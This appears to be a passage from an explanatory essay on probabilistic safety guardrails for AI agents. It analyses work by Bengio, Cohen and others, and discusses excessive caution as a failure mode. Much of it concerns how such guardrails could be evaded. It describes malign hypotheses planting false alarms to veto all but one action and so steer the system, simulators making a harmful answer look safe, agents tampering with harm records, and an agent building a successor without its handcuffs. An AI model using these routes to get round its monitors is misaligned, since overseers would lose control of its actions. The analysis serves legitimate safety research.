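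The experiment tested each of four guardrails in 10,000 games at various thresholds. One used the highest estimate in the top set, one used the product rule for independent data, one used the average, and one used the true hidden list, which would not be available in practice.

With α close to 0, the top-set guardrail rejected almost all actions. Few games ended in an explosion, but the agent earned little reward, even when the guardrail allowed a higher chance of harm. The paper reports deaths and rewards but not how often safe actions were blocked. The guardrail rejected so many actions because every hidden list is equally plausible at the start, and for any arm there is a list on which all its features yield reward. The guardrail therefore estimates that an arm with five features is more likely than not to explode, whatever its real danger.

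With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail did about as well as the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. The product rule was about as cautious as the top set with a small α, although the data were not independent. Each list starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so the second bound guarantees a failure rate below 1% here only if α is below about 1 in 100,000.

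Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions at a threshold of 10%, because it checks each action separately. Over 25 actions, a 10% risk each time gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

In another test, the agent chose arms at random with no guardrail. With a large α, the highest risk estimate in the top set exceeded the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms that really had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, the estimate was usually too low. The good overall rate came from less dangerous arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

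### Hidden dangers and false alarms

None of the 1,024 hypotheses in this experiment had aims of its own. The bound for dependent data still applies if some hypotheses do. Any conclusion drawn from it about malign hypotheses is an inference not made in the 2024 paper.

While the true hypothesis is in the top set, a malign hypothesis can't bring the highest danger estimate below the true hypothesis's estimate. Suppose a malign hypothesis has 99% of the weight and assigns zero danger to the cleanup program, while Wiper is true and has the other 1%. The average falls to 0.6%, but the highest estimate is still 60%. Adding more reassuring hypotheses doesn't lower it, provided α is small enough to keep Wiper in the set. If malign hypotheses outweigh the true one by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, α has to be below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the set then also includes every alarming hypothesis with a similar weight.

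The paper considers a related case, in which one hypothesis predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when somebody records it. Their predictions match as long as the records are accurate, so their relative weights don't change. If an agent tampers with the records, the data favour the second hypothesis. But with a small enough α, both are probably still in the top set before the first tampering. If the first hypothesis counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the tampering.

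Inventing a danger is much easier. In the earlier purchasing example, a hypothesis needed more than 62.5% of the weight to steer the system away from supplier B, but under the cautious rule 1% can be enough. As in that example, the hypothesis loses no weight for the false alarm.

An agent that can veto actions can also steer the system by vetoing everything except the action it wants. Suppose 1,024 programs could do the cleanup and all of them are safe. If a malign hypothesis predicts disaster for every program except one, the system will run that one. The agent has made a ten-bit choice without being caught in an error. The program must also be safe enough under the true hypothesis, so the agent can't get a clearly harmful action approved this way. But it can choose an outcome that the designers didn't define as harmful, or a series of actions that each carry a small risk. A hundred independent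 actions with a 1% risk each have a 63% chance of causing harm at least once.

A single plausible hypothesis is enough to block a program, and rival agents' hypotheses can't outweigh it as they can in a mixture. If two malign hypotheses each permit only one program, and the two programs differ, the guardrail blocks every program. An agent that wants the system to do nothing can therefore succeed through one hypothesis alone.

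Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem. They note that some simple hypotheses may predict harm from harmless actions however much data they fit, and they suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. If the mentor runs a forbidden program and nothing bad happens, the result refutes the prediction of harm. They don't consider a hypothesis whose false predictions of harm serve a purpose. Such a hypothesis could predict disaster only when the machine runs the program, so the mentor's demonstration would not refute it.

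### Agents that assume the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an earlier design that uses false alarms as protection. Its reward-seeking agent takes the highest-weighted hypotheses until together they hold a share β of the total weight, such as 95%, and picks the plan with the best worst case among them. It defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every plan has a worst case of zero. In the long run, its plans are at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability that it defers goes to zero.

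Take any event that has never happened, such as the deletion of every document on the computer. The list contains a hypothesis that matches the true one until this event and then predicts zero reward forever. It is false, but it fits the data as well as the truth does, so it keeps a fixed fraction *c* of the true hypothesis's weight. As long as it is among the hypotheses considered, any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

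$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

For *w* = 10% and *c* = 1/1,000, β must be at least 99.9999% to keep this below 1%. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, but a program must be able to recognise it within the computational limits they set for the hypotheses. The agent also avoids unprecedented good events for the same reason.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets a similar effect from an ordinary mixture. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the hypotheses may predict rewards as low as −*L*. If hypotheses with a combined weight *p* predict −*L* forever, the expected value of any plan is at most 1 − (*L* + 1)*p*. The agent hands control to a mentor when the value of its best plan is −1 or less. With *L* = 1,999, a one-in-a-thousand probability of an unavoidable disaster is enough to make it hand over control.

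They prove a limit on the expected number of these handovers, since the agent learns each time a predicted disaster doesn't happen. The limit doesn't solve the problem of selective vetoes, which their paper doesn't discuss. If a hypothesis predicts disaster for only one action, the agent's other plans still look good, so it avoids that action without calling the mentor. The mentor also takes over at random times and might then try the action, but the chance that such a takeover begins at step *t* is only *t*^(−1/3), or 1% at step one million.

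Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent is uncomputable and can't achieve results that require abilities its mentors lack. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A guardrail is only as trustworthy as the system that estimates harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a *Scientist AI* that explains and predicts but has no goals in the world. One part generates hypotheses about the data, and another answers questions by averaging over those hypotheses. A separate agent may propose actions, and the guardrail can block them if harm is plausible under any reasonable reading of the safety rules.

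Several features are meant to stop an agent from arising inside the predictor. Its training objective depends on fixed data, not on the effects of its predictions. It keeps no memory between questions, and users can ask it to assume that its answer will have no effect on the world.

Bengio and colleagues also respond to Christiano's 2016 post. They argue that ten extra bits of instructions for a hidden agent would divide a hypothesis's prior weight by 1,024, and that planning a takeover would use up scarce computation and make predictions worse. They add that this threat needs more research. The first point repeats the "malign implies complex" objection, which doesn't apply to agents that arise from running a short program. The second is stronger, but a limit on computation, like a steep speed prior, may still favour a compact agent with its own aims.

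*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) criticises the use of a Scientist AI as a filter for a more powerful agent. According to its theorems, such a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt. It also questions why anyone would use the untrusted agent if the Scientist AI is equally capable.

The team later published a more formal safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). They train the predictor on records that distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true", so that it explains what people say instead of imitating them. Training must never favour a predictor because of the effects its answers would have. Separate code withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the probability of harm by more than a set amount.

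This guardrail averages the risk estimates across hypotheses instead of using the highest. A false alarm with 1% of the weight can therefore add at most one percentage point to the estimated risk, so it is less likely to block an action. But averaging gives up the protection of the 2024 bound. For the cleanup program, the guardrail would start from an estimate of 0.735% instead of 60%. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an intermediate response, requiring further checks or human approval before a doubtful action goes ahead.

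In their main theorem, Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by training loss. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can increase a group's share. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. To illustrate why *R* should be tiny, they imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to miss 100 dangerous messages to each of 100 users to count as dangerous. If each miss had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

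The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, and a single agent inside the network could cause all 10,000. The danger then depends on how readily training produces such an agent, which is part of what *C* measures. They argue that *C* should be small because training never rewards harmful effects, but they can't calculate it. The argument also concerns harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones, whereas launching the wrong program may take only one error.

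They also consider a hidden malicious agent among the predictor's explanations, which they expect people could find by asking the predictor to explain the data. They add that a hypothesis about such an agent would predict the harm it does, so the guardrail would become more cautious.

That reply works less well against simulators, whom they don't discuss. Simulators could make everything go well in their simulation after they get the answer they want, as they do in Matolcsi's story about the oracle. The hypothesis would then predict no harm, and the guardrail would release the answer. The theorem can't rule this out, because it measures danger using the ideal Bayesian predictor's beliefs and assumes that a guardrail based on those beliefs would be safe.
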